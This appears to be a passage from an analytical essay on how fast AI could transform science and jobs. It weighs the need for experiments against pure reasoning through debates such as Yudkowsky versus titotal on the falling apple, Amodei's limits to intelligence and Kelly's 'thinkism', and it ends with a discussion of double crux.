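Other waits are harder to shorten. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) points out that robots can handle liquids faster but can't speed up the underlying biology. It also cites a finding that peer review took 17 weeks, though reviewers spent only about six hours on each review per round. Two people who agree that "research takes time" might be thinking of different delays, one of biological processes and the other of peer review, and so should expect AI to help by very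 different amounts.

The wait also differs between fields, so a single value of d for "the real world" would hide most of the variation. In mathematics the wait can be close to zero, because a computer can check a formal proof. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore predicts that theoretical subjects will speed up first, and that the pace in other fields will depend on how well they can remove the bottleneck of checking results.

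Running experiments in parallel can reduce the number of rounds, but it takes more experiments in total. Suppose a dial has a million settings, and each test shows only whether a setting is too high or too low. Testing one setting at a time takes about 20 rounds, because each test halves the range. Testing 999 settings at once takes only two rounds, but 1,998 tests instead of 20. GPT-5's project also ran experiments in parallel, with between 1,656 and 7,809 different mixtures in each round. This approach doesn't work when each round needs something that the last one produced, as when breeding successive generations of mice.

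Simulations can replace some real rounds. If AI could instantly simulate 90 of the 100 rounds in the example, the project would take 120 days. But a simulator is built from what people or AI systems already know, so using one is closer to reasoning than to gaining new experience. When Reed says that nobody can simulate a market, Reed is in effect claiming that some rounds will always have to be real.

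Greater intelligence could help researchers choose more informative experiments, which would reduce n, and quicker ones, which would reduce d. For automated laboratories, *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) treats whether the AI can propose a good next experiment as a separate problem from whether it accounts for how long that experiment will take to run and measure.

It is hard to tell how many rounds of experiments GPT-5's reasoning saved. Before seeing the previous record-holders' paper, GPT-5 suggested several ingredients that had been critical to their result, which is some evidence that reasoning can replace experiments. But the big improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 got that paper, internet access and more detailed data all at once, and the staff had just improved the DNA template and the cell extract.

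### What the model leaves out

The model treats every wait as equally long, which can be misleading. Suppose that 99 of the 100 rounds take a day each and the last is a clinical trial that takes 901 days. The average wait is still 10 days, but skipping 90 of the short rounds saves only about 90 days instead of 900. In medicine, a few long trials often account for most of the waiting, so an AI that needed far fewer experiments might still not produce drugs much sooner.

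The model is too pessimistic in other ways. A fast AI could use the waiting time to plan for every possible result, or start the next experiment based on a guess about the result. It could also invent a faster kind of experiment, which would reduce d as the project goes on.

There is no term for money either, even though testing 999 settings at once costs a lot more than testing one. The time counted ends when the AI has learned what it needs, so it excludes any time businesses or hospitals then take to adopt the result.

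### Placing people on a grid

The importance of empirical learning and its tractability don't correspond neatly to n and d. The wait and how much can be run in parallel are both matters of tractability, but the number of rounds depends on both importance and tractability. AI might skip a round because it could work out the answer from what it already knew, which would make experience less important, or because it had learned twice as much from the previous round, which would make experience more tractable.

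With that caveat, the two halves give a grid:

| | Experience is quick and cheap to get and use | Experience is slow or expensive to get and use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **AI needs little new experience** | Rapid takeoff | Rapid takeoff is still likely |
| **AI needs a lot of new experience** | Rapid takeoff is possible (Davidson) | Feedback-bound progress (Reed) |

Yudkowsky's 2008 position belongs in the top row because he thought a well-designed mind would need very little data, and it hardly matters which column he is in. Davidson accepts in an essay for Forethought that AI will need data about most jobs, and so belongs in the bottom row, though nearer the middle than Reed.

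Yudkowsky and Davidson both expect rapid takeoff, but for different reasons, so different evidence should change their minds. If we learned that businesses would refuse for decades to let AI learn from their work, Davidson would have to give up the one-year forecast, while someone with Yudkowsky's view could keep it. Learning that even very intelligent systems need about as many experiments as human scientists do would be a serious problem for Yudkowsky's view, but Davidson could still hope that the experiments could be run quickly.

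Forecasters can even arrive at the same number for different reasons, and comparing their totals won't reveal the disagreement. Suppose one forecaster thinks a project needs 10 rounds with a wait of 100 days each, and another thinks it needs 100 rounds with a wait of 10 days each. If AI thinks 100 times faster than people, both expect the project to take about 1,000 days. If someone then builds a laboratory that returns any result within 10 days, the first forecaster should expect 102 days, while the second has no reason to change the forecast.

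Someone's place on the grid can also vary by skill. A person can consistently think that AI needs little new experience to do mathematics but a great deal to run a hospital, so it helps to ask which skill they have in mind before placing them.

### Amodei's limits to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out an influential account of these limits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He asks how much extra intelligence would help when other things are scarce, much as economists ask how much an extra worker adds when land or machinery is scarce, and lists five factors that could limit the benefit.

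| Factor | Amodei's example | Place in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments often build on earlier ones. | A minimum d, and a minimum n |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them. | One round with a very long d, because someone has to build a bigger accelerator first |
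| Intrinsic complexity | In a chaotic system, much more computing power lets you predict only slightly further ahead. | None, since extra rounds may not help |
| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials, and people are slow to change their habits. | A longer d, plus a delay in adoption that the model omits |
| Physical laws | Chips can hold only so many transistors, and computing takes a minimum amount of energy. | A maximum s, and a minimum d |

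The exact speed of thinking matters little here. In the example with 100 rounds, an AI that thinks 10 times faster than people takes 1,200 days, and one that thinks 100 times faster takes 1,020.

Amodei guesses that AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that better thinking could make these discoveries at least ten times as frequent. For example, the gene-editing tool CRISPR comes from part of the bacterial immune system that scientists had known about since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. Amodei also notes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than waiting for experiments.

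This is reasonable evidence that biology is short of good ideas as well as results, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. We remember CRISPR because it worked. Researchers in the 1980s knew about many other odd features of bacteria, and finding out which were useful may have taken a lot of experiments.

Amodei doesn't expect biology to go 100 times faster, because experiments take time (d in the model) and scientists have to repeat them an "irreducible" number of times (n) to learn things they can't deduce. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, yet open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10, even though the rate could be about the same. In ten years, AI could carry out a huge number of projects side by side with time for several rounds of each, whereas in one year many of them would have to work the first time.

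*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) gets the same 5 to 10 years from Amdahl's law. If 90% of scientific work is routine and the other 10% has to happen in sequence, speeding up the routine part makes science at most 10 times faster. The 10% is an assumption, so the match with Amodei's estimate proves little. The paper also assumes that AI mainly speeds up routine experiments and analysis, while insights remain slow. Amodei expects insights to come quickly and experiments to be slow. The limit in the paper would therefore loosen if AI became more insightful, whereas Amodei's would loosen if laboratories became faster.

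Amodei expects the limits to loosen over time as AI finds ways around them. For instance, AI might replace some animal experiments with experiments on cells. He also thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge trials to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. If he is right, an AI that designs better drugs would also shorten their trials.

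This puts Amodei in the bottom row of the grid, somewhere between Davidson and Reed. He expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks this will affect the rest of science less than people imagine, because the other factors will still limit progress there. In a later interview, quoted in the LessWrong thread *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much better at such problems than 100 million geniuses, since "at some level, you just have to try things."

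Several commenters in the thread thought this underestimated how much a superintelligence could learn from existing data. One agreed that AI would still need experiments to find out how biology works, but doubted it would need nearly as many as people do. So this commenter and Amodei agree that n is above zero but disagree about how far intelligence can reduce it.

### Short maps and long lists

Others have tried to map the cruxes about takeoff before. The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) turned an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah into a software model of the main disagreements about catastrophic risk from AI, with room for people to enter their own probabilities. One of the project's posts, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, splits the question of fast takeoff into four:

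- Will AI that improves AI cause an intelligence explosion?
- Will there be a sudden jump in ability around human level, even without self-improvement?
- How fast will the economy grow afterwards?
- Will many projects have comparably powerful AI, or only a few?

The post uses these questions to compare several people. Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano both expect an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky also expects a sudden jump and thinks a few projects will hold most of the power, while Christiano expects neither. Hanson expects no intelligence explosion, yet thinks the economy will double every few weeks or months. If you asked only about the explosion, you would put Hanson with the sceptics, who expect each doubling to take years.

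The dispute between Davidson and Reed arises further up the map. For a software-driven explosion, *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* requires that further gains in intelligence depend mainly on earlier gains rather than on, say, physical processes that nobody can speed up. This is a single yes-or-no question, so it can't distinguish someone who expects many quick rounds of improvement from someone who expects a few slow ones. Reed's answer might also depend on whether "intelligence" includes the ability to run a company.

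Wiblin more recently lists four cruxes between people who expect superintelligence around 2028 and people who think it is 15 to 25 years away. Two are whether automating research would help much if computing power is scarce, and how wide a range of skills AI needs before it can improve itself without people. The other two fit the grid fairly well. The first is whether current systems lack some crucial ability that is hard to train, such as learning from little data, which is mainly about tractability. The second is how far training on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, improves AI at messier work. This is mainly about importance, because if such training helps a lot, AI needs less experience of the messier work.

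The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took the opposite approach in *The Crux List*, which contains hundreds of questions that might change someone's estimate of the risk of losing control of AI. On nanotechnology and synthetic biology, he asks whether AI could get the necessary knowledge by calculation alone and, if not, how much and what kind of iteration it would need. These are close to the questions in this section. But he concludes from the list as a whole that "there is no compact central disagreement".

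That may well be true of catastrophic risk, which involves issues as varied as property rights and whether AI systems would cooperate with each other. But disagreements on narrower questions could still come down to a few points. How soon AI will learn most jobs is much narrower, and Davidson and Reed already agree on much of it.

A short map is better when people are discussing the same question and want to find where they disagree, because they have time to consider each answer properly. Its main risk is leaving out somebody's crux, and the MTAIR team asks readers to point out any uncertainty the model misses. A long list is better for finding considerations you have overlooked. Mowshowitz advises against reading it straight through and suggests stopping to think about questions you had never considered. Two people with an hour to talk would probably get lost in it. They could go through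 the relevant parts separately beforehand, mark the questions where the opposite answer would change their forecast by ten percentage points or more, and make a short map from those.

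## Using extreme cases to test how much thinking alone can do

One way to find out how much someone thinks AI must learn from experience is to ask what a hypothetical AI could work out with unlimited time to think and almost no data. Because this AI never gets more data, the answer doesn't depend on how quickly AI can collect it. If two people still disagree, they must disagree about how much data AI needs.

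Their reasons matter as well as their answers. One person might object that the data doesn't contain the answer, while another might agree that it does but object that no computer could extract it. These objections have different implications for the AI systems that people will actually build.

### The falling apple

The standard example comes from Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140, and one night the stars start to flicker, sending a binary message at one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have about 4.2 million bits, which seem to form a single picture of another universe. They study it for ten years before the next picture arrives. By the fifth picture, they know enough of that universe's physics to predict almost exactly what they will see.

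The senders are less intelligent than the humans and think far more slowly. The humans trick them into building nanotechnology within three days of the senders' time, which is half a billion years for the humans. In this allegory, the humans represent the AI, and the alien senders represent us.

Yudkowsky then makes a claim about the real world. He imagines a "Bayesian superintelligence", an ideal reasoner that gives every hypothesis a probability and revises it correctly after each observation. If it watched a falling apple through a webcam, he writes, by the third frame it would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps not the dominant one compared with Newton's mechanics.

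A computational physicist who writes as titotal set out to refute this claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), taking it to mean that the AI would think Newton's theory very likely and Einstein's fairly likely. Yudkowsky may have meant only that the AI would come up with the equations, but titotal points out that a monkey at a typewriter could do that too, and that what matters is whether the AI could use what it had learned.

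The weaker reading has another problem. Yudkowsky's ideal is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives more weight to simpler ones. Those hypotheses include relativity before the reasoner sees any frames, so the claim is only interesting if relativity ends up with a reasonable share of the probability.

### How much the frames contain

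One bit of data can eliminate, on average, at most half of the remaining probability. Picking one hypothesis out of a billion equally likely ones therefore takes about 30 bits, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. An uncompressed frame from a basic webcam, with 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, has about 7.4 million bits, so three frames seem to contain far more data than anyone would need to identify the laws of physics.

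But a bit helps you choose between two hypotheses only if they make different predictions about it. titotal notes that in a dark room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera provides hardly more information than a Game Boy camera. Yudkowsky accepts the principle, and says that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

Newton's and Einstein's theories make almost identical predictions about apples. Over a fall of height h, the relativistic corrections are of order gh/c², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and c is the speed of light. For a fall of one metre this is about 9.8/(9 × 10^16), or 1.1 parts in 10^16. The two theories would therefore place the apple about 10^-16 metres apart, which is less than a tenth of the width of a proton. If the webcam's 480 rows of pixels cover one metre, each row covers about two millimetres. (Even a one-metre fall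 is generous. At 30 frames per second, three frames cover a fifteenth of a second, in which a dropped apple falls about two centimetres.)

More frames would hardly help. If each frame gives the apple's position with a random error of typical size σ, and the theories' predictions differ by δ, each frame provides about 0.7(δ/σ)² bits of evidence on average. If σ is a millimetre, that is around 10^-26 bits. The AI would need about 10^26 frames to get one bit, and recording them would take several million times the age of the universe.

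Even Newton's theory of gravity is hard to infer from the frames. The Earth's pull changes by only about 3 parts in 10 million over a metre, so the AI couldn't tell that gravity weakens with distance. titotal argues that two apples falling side by side would seem to be evidence against Newton, because they would move in the same direction and not towards each other. The apples do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the AI would have to assume an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. It would be simpler to assume that everything accelerates downwards, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

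The case for relativity must therefore depend on its simplicity. In Solomonoff induction, each extra bit in a theory's shortest description halves its initial weight. If relativity took ten more bits to describe than Newton's theory, it would start out about a thousand times less likely, and the frames would barely change that ratio. If it took a hundred more bits, it would be so unlikely that the AI could ignore it.

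Nobody in the argument calculated how much the theories differ in simplicity. One commenter on LessWrong thought relativity might be about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind that knew curved geometry as well as we know flat geometry. titotal replied that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols to write down, and that a programmer simulating an apple in a room would use neither theory, just a constant downward force. The commenter answered that a theory can be simple to state and still be hard to compute with. This is right, but it doesn't do much to answer titotal's second point, because a constant downward force seems both simple to state and easy to compute with.

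Another commenter pointed out that a hypothesis has to explain the pixels as well as the physics, so it must also describe a camera, a planet and apples. These probably take many more bits to describe than the laws of nature do. The shortest explanation of three frames might therefore use more complicated laws that produce the picture more directly.

Yudkowsky's defenders said an ideal reasoner would learn from much more than the apple's motion. For instance, it could infer that its universe allows chemistry, life and camera builders. One defender suggested that any photograph taken in sunlight contains evidence of relativity, because the sun's gravity makes its light slightly redder. This shift is real, but it is about two parts in a million, and a webcam measures only three broad bands of colour.

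titotal had also played a trick on readers. The pictures of an apple and of grass in the essay were computer-generated, and the software behind them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. Some commenters replied that somebody in a real universe must still have made the pictures. That's true, but it is a long way from there to general relativity.

titotal seems to be right about the strong version of the claim. The weak version depends on a comparison of simplicity that nobody has made. But Yudkowsky's broader point, that people make poor use of the data they have, doesn't depend on the apple. titotal also thinks an AI could discover the laws of physics much faster than people did if it had the same experimental results.

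### Whether a real reasoner could get close to the limit

*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked on AI at Amazon and Google Brain, argues that no superintelligence would find relativity in the three frames even if they contained enough information. Similarly, a map and a list of cities contain everything you need to find the shortest route through all the cities, but with a couple of hundred cities, trying every route would take longer than the universe will last.

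The essay argues that learning is also slow because each idea builds on earlier ones. For example, you can't learn to exponentiate before you learn to multiply. On this view, an AI that seemed to skip steps would have to be reusing knowledge from elsewhere, including any correct assumptions its designers had built in, so a superintelligence that knows nothing is a contradiction.

The cities example is weaker than it looks because nobody has to try every route. Mathematicians have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points, and a nearly shortest route is usually good enough. A commenter also brought up AlphaZero's rapid mastery of chess, but AlphaZero could play as many practice games as it needed because the rules of chess are a perfect simulator of the game. Nobody has a simulator like that for biology or business.

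Another commenter observed that human DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, so people can't be born with much knowledge, yet they learn quickly. The essay's author was surprised and partly conceded the point, but suspected that the machinery that turns DNA into a brain also contains a lot of information.

The most important reply for real AI is that it will start with far more than three frames. It will have most of recorded science and, by one commenter's estimate, tens of thousands of years of video and audio. titotal agrees that no real AI would be nearly as constrained as the one in the thought experiment. Even the humans in Yudkowsky's story start with mathematics and physics, and they read a few of the aliens' physics papers before they escape. They learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did, but they still need someone to have done those experiments.

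A more useful extreme case therefore gives the AI unlimited thinking and everything people have ever recorded, but no new experiments.

### Kelly's "thinkism"

In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objects to a scenario in which an AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power, solves protein folding in a few hours, orders proteins by email and has primitive nanotechnology within days. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems like these. He thinks no intelligence could learn how the human body works just by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it. Similarly, he argues that physicists who were 1,000 times smarter but had no particle collider "will know nothing new".

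Kelly points out, as Amodei later does, that experiments on living cells can go only as fast as the cells do. A simulated cell can run faster, but researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells. Kelly expects AI to accelerate science, perhaps significantly, but not to cure ageing within a few years.

Michael Anissimov's reply, *Think Twice* (2013), separates the question of how much data a reasoner needs to reach a conclusion from the question of whether experiments can go faster than they do now. Kelly had treated these as one question. They roughly correspond to the importance and tractability of empirical learning.

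Anissimov discusses how much data a reasoner needs, giving examples of people who had what they needed for an invention but didn't think of it. The ancient Greeks and Romans could have built hot-air balloons, but as far as we know nobody flew one until 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but microscopes came more than two thousand years later. Such long delays suggest that ideas can be scarcer than materials, but they don't show that anyone could have built a good microscope on the first attempt.

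Anissimov also cites a study in which half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. The participants already knew what Napoleon looked like, though, and choosing among a thousand familiar faces takes only about ten bits. The example shows how useful a little data is when you already know a lot. That is encouraging for an AI that has read very widely, but less so if it is studying something that nobody has ever observed.

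Anissimov suggests speeding up experimental work by running experiments more quickly, making them smaller, running many at once and choosing better ones. One robotic system could already test 1,536 compounds at a time. He thinks a more intelligent researcher might learn as much from ten experiments as a less intelligent one would from a thousand, though he gives no evidence for these numbers. He accepts that some experiments are necessary, so he and Kelly disagree about how many are needed and how long they take.

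Yudkowsky's current position is similar. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, accepts that even a civilisation of brilliant, very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for experimental results. But it argues that more thinking can often replace a test, lead to a quicker one, or make sense of a complicated experiment that answers several questions at once. When designers can't tell which of several theories is right, they can sometimes build something that works under all of them.

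People already think more before they build when testing is expensive. Software is cheap to test, so programmers write something that half works and then fix it. Engineers think much harder before launching a space probe, because testing one in use is very expensive. This is good evidence that thinking can replace some trial and error, though the engineers also rely on parts already tested on Earth.

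The supplement also argues that Einstein's theory didn't have to wait for the eclipse observations of 1919, because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't. This seems right, but Einstein could do without new data because astronomers had already spent more than a century making the observations that revealed the oddity.

### Designing nanotechnology without trial and error

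The scenario Kelly objected to ends with nanotechnology. A separate test case is now whether an AI could, without experiments, design tiny machines that copy themselves and aren't based on existing life. Nobody has built one, and it isn't certain that anyone can.

In *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, the forum user dankrad grants that an AI could learn from much less data than people need, but argues that it would still need some. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have measured how every component behaves, but nobody has made or measured the components of these nanomachines.

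Simulating them exactly instead would take too much computation, even though physicists know the relevant laws very well. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. Storing their exact joint quantum state on a coarse grid, with ten points in each direction, would take 10^84 numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations, which often work well. But an engineer trying to build this kind of nanotechnology reported that simulations of the necessary reactions that used little computation had made very precise predictions that failed in the laboratory.

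In the first reply to dankrad, someone who appears to be Yudkowsky argues that the same style of argument would have led to the wrong conclusion about proteins. In 2008, people told him that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how proteins fold. He had claimed only that it could do so for proteins specially chosen to be easy to predict. AlphaFold 2, which is far less capable than a superintelligence, later learned to predict the structures of natural proteins in general.

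This should make anyone cautious about calling a problem impossible for a superintelligence. But AlphaFold 2 learned from a database of well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over about fifty years. It shows that existing data can contain much more information than experts expect, but also that someone has to collect the data first. dankrad adds that all proteins consist of the same few building blocks, so researchers knew a lot about them before AlphaFold. Predicting a protein's shape also doesn't tell you everything about what it does.

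Another commenter answers by quoting Drexler's book *Radical Abundance*. Drexler argues that engineers don't need to know everything, because they can avoid what they don't understand or allow for it with a margin of safety. They built bridges long before anyone could calculate the stresses. Nobody can predict the turbulence inside a water pipe, but water still comes out of the tap. An AI could similarly look for the few designs whose behavior it could predict reliably.

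This is a strong argument that the AI wouldn't have to simulate everything, but it would still need measurements. In Drexler's own example, engineers learn the strength of steel by looking it up in a table or by pulling on a sample until it breaks. dankrad adds that finding reliable designs, such as a good transistor, took a lot of experimentation.

The same commenter suggests that people need so many experiments partly because they make so many reasoning mistakes. Experiments supply facts that nobody knew, and they also catch errors in plans that looked sound. An AI that rarely made errors would need far fewer experiments to catch them, but it would still need the missing facts. Someone who has mostly seen experiments catch errors will probably expect more from a superintelligence than someone who has mostly seen them produce surprising results.

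In a separate argument on LessWrong, one person asked the nanotechnology engineer to imagine 10,000 of the best human engineers and scientists with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but with limited computing power and no useful experiments. The person who proposed this gave them perhaps a 40% chance of designing working nanotechnology. The engineer said "absolutely not" and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding behind their back, which a billion years of thinking wouldn't help with. The comparison is only fair if the published data contains no information about the answer, and they disagreed about whether it does.

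### What the objections reveal

An extreme case is most useful when it leads to an objection that would also apply to real AI. The table lists the main objections from these arguments and the kind of evidence that should weaken each one.

| Objection | What should weaken it |
| --- | --- |
| The data doesn't contain the answer. | Someone finds the answer, or a similar one, in data that already existed. |
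| The answer is in the data, but finding it takes too much computing. | Someone finds a cheap approximation that holds up when tested. |
| Reasoning goes wrong without frequent checks. | AI designs complicated things that work the first time. |
| AI could choose the right experiments, but they take too long. | Laboratories get results much faster. |

Only the last objection is about tractability, and people often shift to it during an argument. After dankrad said that the AI would need a feedback loop, the commenter who had quoted Drexler replied that the AI could build experiments into its plan, and that they needn't take long. That might be true, but the commenter has then conceded that the AI needs new data.

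*Where do you lie on two axes of world manipulability* (2023) similarly separates what is physically possible from what a superintelligence could achieve with reasonable time and resources. It also acknowledges a weakness in arguments about superintelligence. However good the case against one technology, someone can always reply that the AI would do something you didn't think of. This reply could be correct, but no argument about a particular technology can refute it. Anyone who relies on it should say what evidence would convince them that AI needs more experience than they thought.

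Even complete agreement about an extreme case may not settle the practical question. Kelly, Anissimov and Yudkowsky all accept that AI would need some experiments, but they disagree about how many. Likewise, Davidson and Reed could agree that three webcam frames are not enough to learn accountancy and still disagree about whether four months of recordings are enough.

A disagreement about an extreme case may not matter much either. The person who gave the 10,000 engineers a 40% chance didn't think it was very important what an extremely powerful superintelligence could do, because they expected weaker AI to make people obsolete first.

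It therefore helps to make the case less extreme one step at a time. You could first give the AI all published research, then ten experiments of its choice, then a thousand, and ask each person when they would expect it to succeed. You could also replace the unlimited thinking with a realistic amount. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, the research group Epoch AI recommends something like this: picking a specific technology, stating your assumptions about the AI (for example, that it can replace any remote worker while running on a single high-end chip), and estimating the time or resources needed to develop the technology. Davidson and Reed could do the same for one job, such as running a chip factory, and compare their estimates of how many months of practice the AI would need.

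## Finding cruxes through conversation

Suppose Davidson guessed that AI would need four months of practice to run a chip factory, and Reed guessed five years. They would know how far apart they were, but not why. Double crux is a method for finding the reason through conversation. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills at workshops, published an account of it in 2016, while its staff were still experimenting with the details.

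### The procedure

CFAR sets four conditions for using the method. Each person has to accept that they might be wrong, assume that the other formed their beliefs honestly, believe that the question has a true answer (even if nobody can find it), and be curious about that answer. Ideally both have agreed to use the method. If only one of them knows it, that person needs to be careful, because a suggestion to discuss "underlying reasons" can sound like a trap to someone who is already angry.

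The conversation then goes roughly as follows:

1. **State the disagreement.** It can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%. A specific case works better than a general one. It is easier to discuss whether Steve should have said hello yesterday than whether Steve should be more sociable.
2. **List your own cruxes separately.** Each person does this before hearing the other's list, so that neither copies. Someone who can't say why they believe a thing can try predicting what would happen if it were true, and see which predictions they care about.
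3. **Compare the lists and look for a shared crux.** The two people must disagree about the statement, and each must be willing to change their mind about the main question because of it.
4. **Make it concrete.** They write the statement down, replace vague words with numbers, and say what someone would observe if it were true. Then they imagine learning the answer and notice whether they feel any reluctance to change their minds.
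5. **Repeat.** The crux becomes the new question, and they look for a crux beneath it, until they reach something they can look up or test.

Finding a shared crux counts as success even if neither person has changed their mind. Call the main claim A and the crux B. The person who believes A has said they would give it up if B were false, and the person who rejects A has said they would accept it if B were true. They still disagree about A, but they agree on how it depends on B, so they will agree about A once they find out whether B is true.

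A commenter on CFAR's account objected that B is then logically equivalent to A, and so can't explain it. This is nearly right for the two people talking, but they connect A and B only because of their other beliefs, and B is usually much easier to check. The swimmers at the lake would accept "it is safe to swim" if and only if they accepted "there are no crocodiles", but they know what to look for only when they check the second claim.

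Many people will not have a crux this clean. CFAR mentions that each person may have about eight reasons for their view, any five of which would be enough to support it. It advises people in this situation to say so and carry on in whatever way seems useful.

### A reconstruction with Davidson and Reed

The following conversation is fictional, but based on what Davidson and Reed have published. Either of them might reject an answer attributed to them here.

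Davidson and Reed would first need to find a claim that one accepts and the other rejects, which is hard. Davidson's forecast is about most of the work in competitive industries, and Reed's denial is about superintelligence in every field, so both could be right.

One claim that might divide them is that if AI takes over AI research and software progress then accelerates, AI will be able to do most of the work in competitive industries within about two years. That allows a year for the explosion and a year for learning the jobs. Reed hasn't given a forecast for this exact claim but expects frictions to add several years, so would probably reject it. The claim assumes that progress accelerates in order to exclude the separate question of whether a shortage of computing power would prevent an explosion.

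**The first candidate is that AI will learn a new job from as little data as a person needs.** This is clearly a crux for Davidson, who accepts that learning every job with today's methods would take years or decades of data collection. If the methods stayed that inefficient, the forecast would fail.

Reed doubts the statement too, citing two researchers who think that models' gains per unit of computing came mostly from better data and less from better algorithms. But Reed's main objection is that better sample efficiency is useless where no relevant data exists. So the first candidate fails as a double crux, because Reed could accept every promising route to efficient learning that Davidson describes and still expect a long delay.

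The second candidate is that **companies can gather the missing data within months**. Davidson thinks they can, if businesses cooperate. Reed expects the data to be neither cheap nor easy to get until AI is in wide use. If gathering it took ten years, Davidson would have to give up the forecast. If it took four months, Reed could no longer say that the relevant data doesn't exist, and would lose the main reason for expecting a delay.

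This candidate is still too vague to check. How much data is "missing" depends on how efficiently AI learns, so this candidate still depends on the first. To separate the two, Davidson and Reed could assume an AI that learns as efficiently as a person, and then pick one job. Suppose an AI company pays insurers to let it record 1,000 claims handlers for four months. At the end, could such an AI handle claims as well as a typical handler?

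The next step is to notice any reluctance. Davidson would probably hesitate over the insurers, since refusal to share data is the bigger worry in the essay for Forethought. Reed would probably hesitate over "at the end", because Reed told Transformer that a first attempt to use such recordings would fail. The second candidate therefore splits into two questions, one about permission and one about whether recordings are enough.

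Davidson and Reed may disagree less about permission than they seem to, since Reed also writes that AI companies would have to entice their customers into sharing data. The permission question is also easier to study now, because anyone can see whether businesses start selling records of their work, what they charge, and whether they insist on exclusive deals. It is harder to test whether recordings are enough before an AI exists that learns as efficiently as a person.

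**The third candidate is that developers can validate a learning algorithm mostly on digital tasks.** It comes from Reed's doubt that researchers in a data centre could tell whether an algorithm was good enough to learn any job while doing it. Reed didn't object that such an AI would still lack data, which suggests that a sufficiently good learner would change Reed's mind after all, and that the first candidate was closer to a double crux than it seemed.

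Davidson thinks developers could judge each algorithm by trying it on very different digital tasks and a few real jobs. If success on digital tasks turned out to be a poor guide to performance in real jobs, developers would have to do much more of the testing in real businesses, where every round takes longer, and an estimate of a year would start to look optimistic.

Researchers could begin testing the third candidate by taking ten existing ways of training a model, ranking them by how quickly the resulting models learn unfamiliar digital tasks, and checking whether the ranking stays the same on real jobs. If the two rankings closely matched, that would favour Davidson's view. Reed could reply that they might not match for methods far better than today's, but would then have to explain why.

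Davidson's forecast requires both the second and third candidates to be true, but Reed could concede one and still expect delay because of the other. Strictly, the double crux is therefore the claim that both are true. This probably happens a lot when one person defends a chain of steps, because every step is a crux for the defender, while a critic who doubts two steps can be wrong about one and still reject the conclusion.

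### The case against double crux

Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, argues that shared cruxes are rare on topics where reasonable people differ. Lewis's own view on whether God exists, for example, rests on many considerations of moderate strength, so if one turned out to be mistaken, the view would shift a little but not reverse. The same is probably true of someone who disagrees, and even if both people had a crux, it might not be the same one. If each person had a crux on 30% of such topics, independently of the other, both would have one on only 9%, and they would share the same crux even less often.

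A crux can also matter more to one person's view than to the other's. Lewis had a bet with the researcher Carl Shulman about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, was doing good research. Losing would have changed Lewis's mind substantially, but Lewis saw no reason why Shulman should react the same way if he lost. Two people can also agree on an answer when one is 51% sure of it and the other is 99% sure. They may disagree about how strong an argument is, and no single fact will settle that.

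Lewis suspects that a good conversation depends mostly on the conditions. Two people who are humble, curious and honest will probably have one whatever method they use. Lewis recommends what very good philosophers already do. Each person offers the considerations that weigh most with them. They then rank these by how far each might move somebody and discuss them in turn, moving on when a topic stops being productive. They tend to leave foundational beliefs alone, because someone is unlikely to give up a whole theory of ethics in one conversation. If one of them hasn't heard of an important argument, they may do better to stop and read about it.

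Double crux could also make people's views less accurate. Someone whose view on a complicated question depends on a single point may simply have overlooked the other considerations. If two such people settle that point, they will both become more confident and may end up further from the truth.

People who taught the method accepted much of this criticism. One of its main developers agreed that it was hard to use. This developer had seen it resolve disagreements completely, but mostly among CFAR's own staff. The developer thought the most useful things to come out of it were the word "crux" and the habit of asking what would change your own mind, and that finding one person's crux was often enough to make progress.

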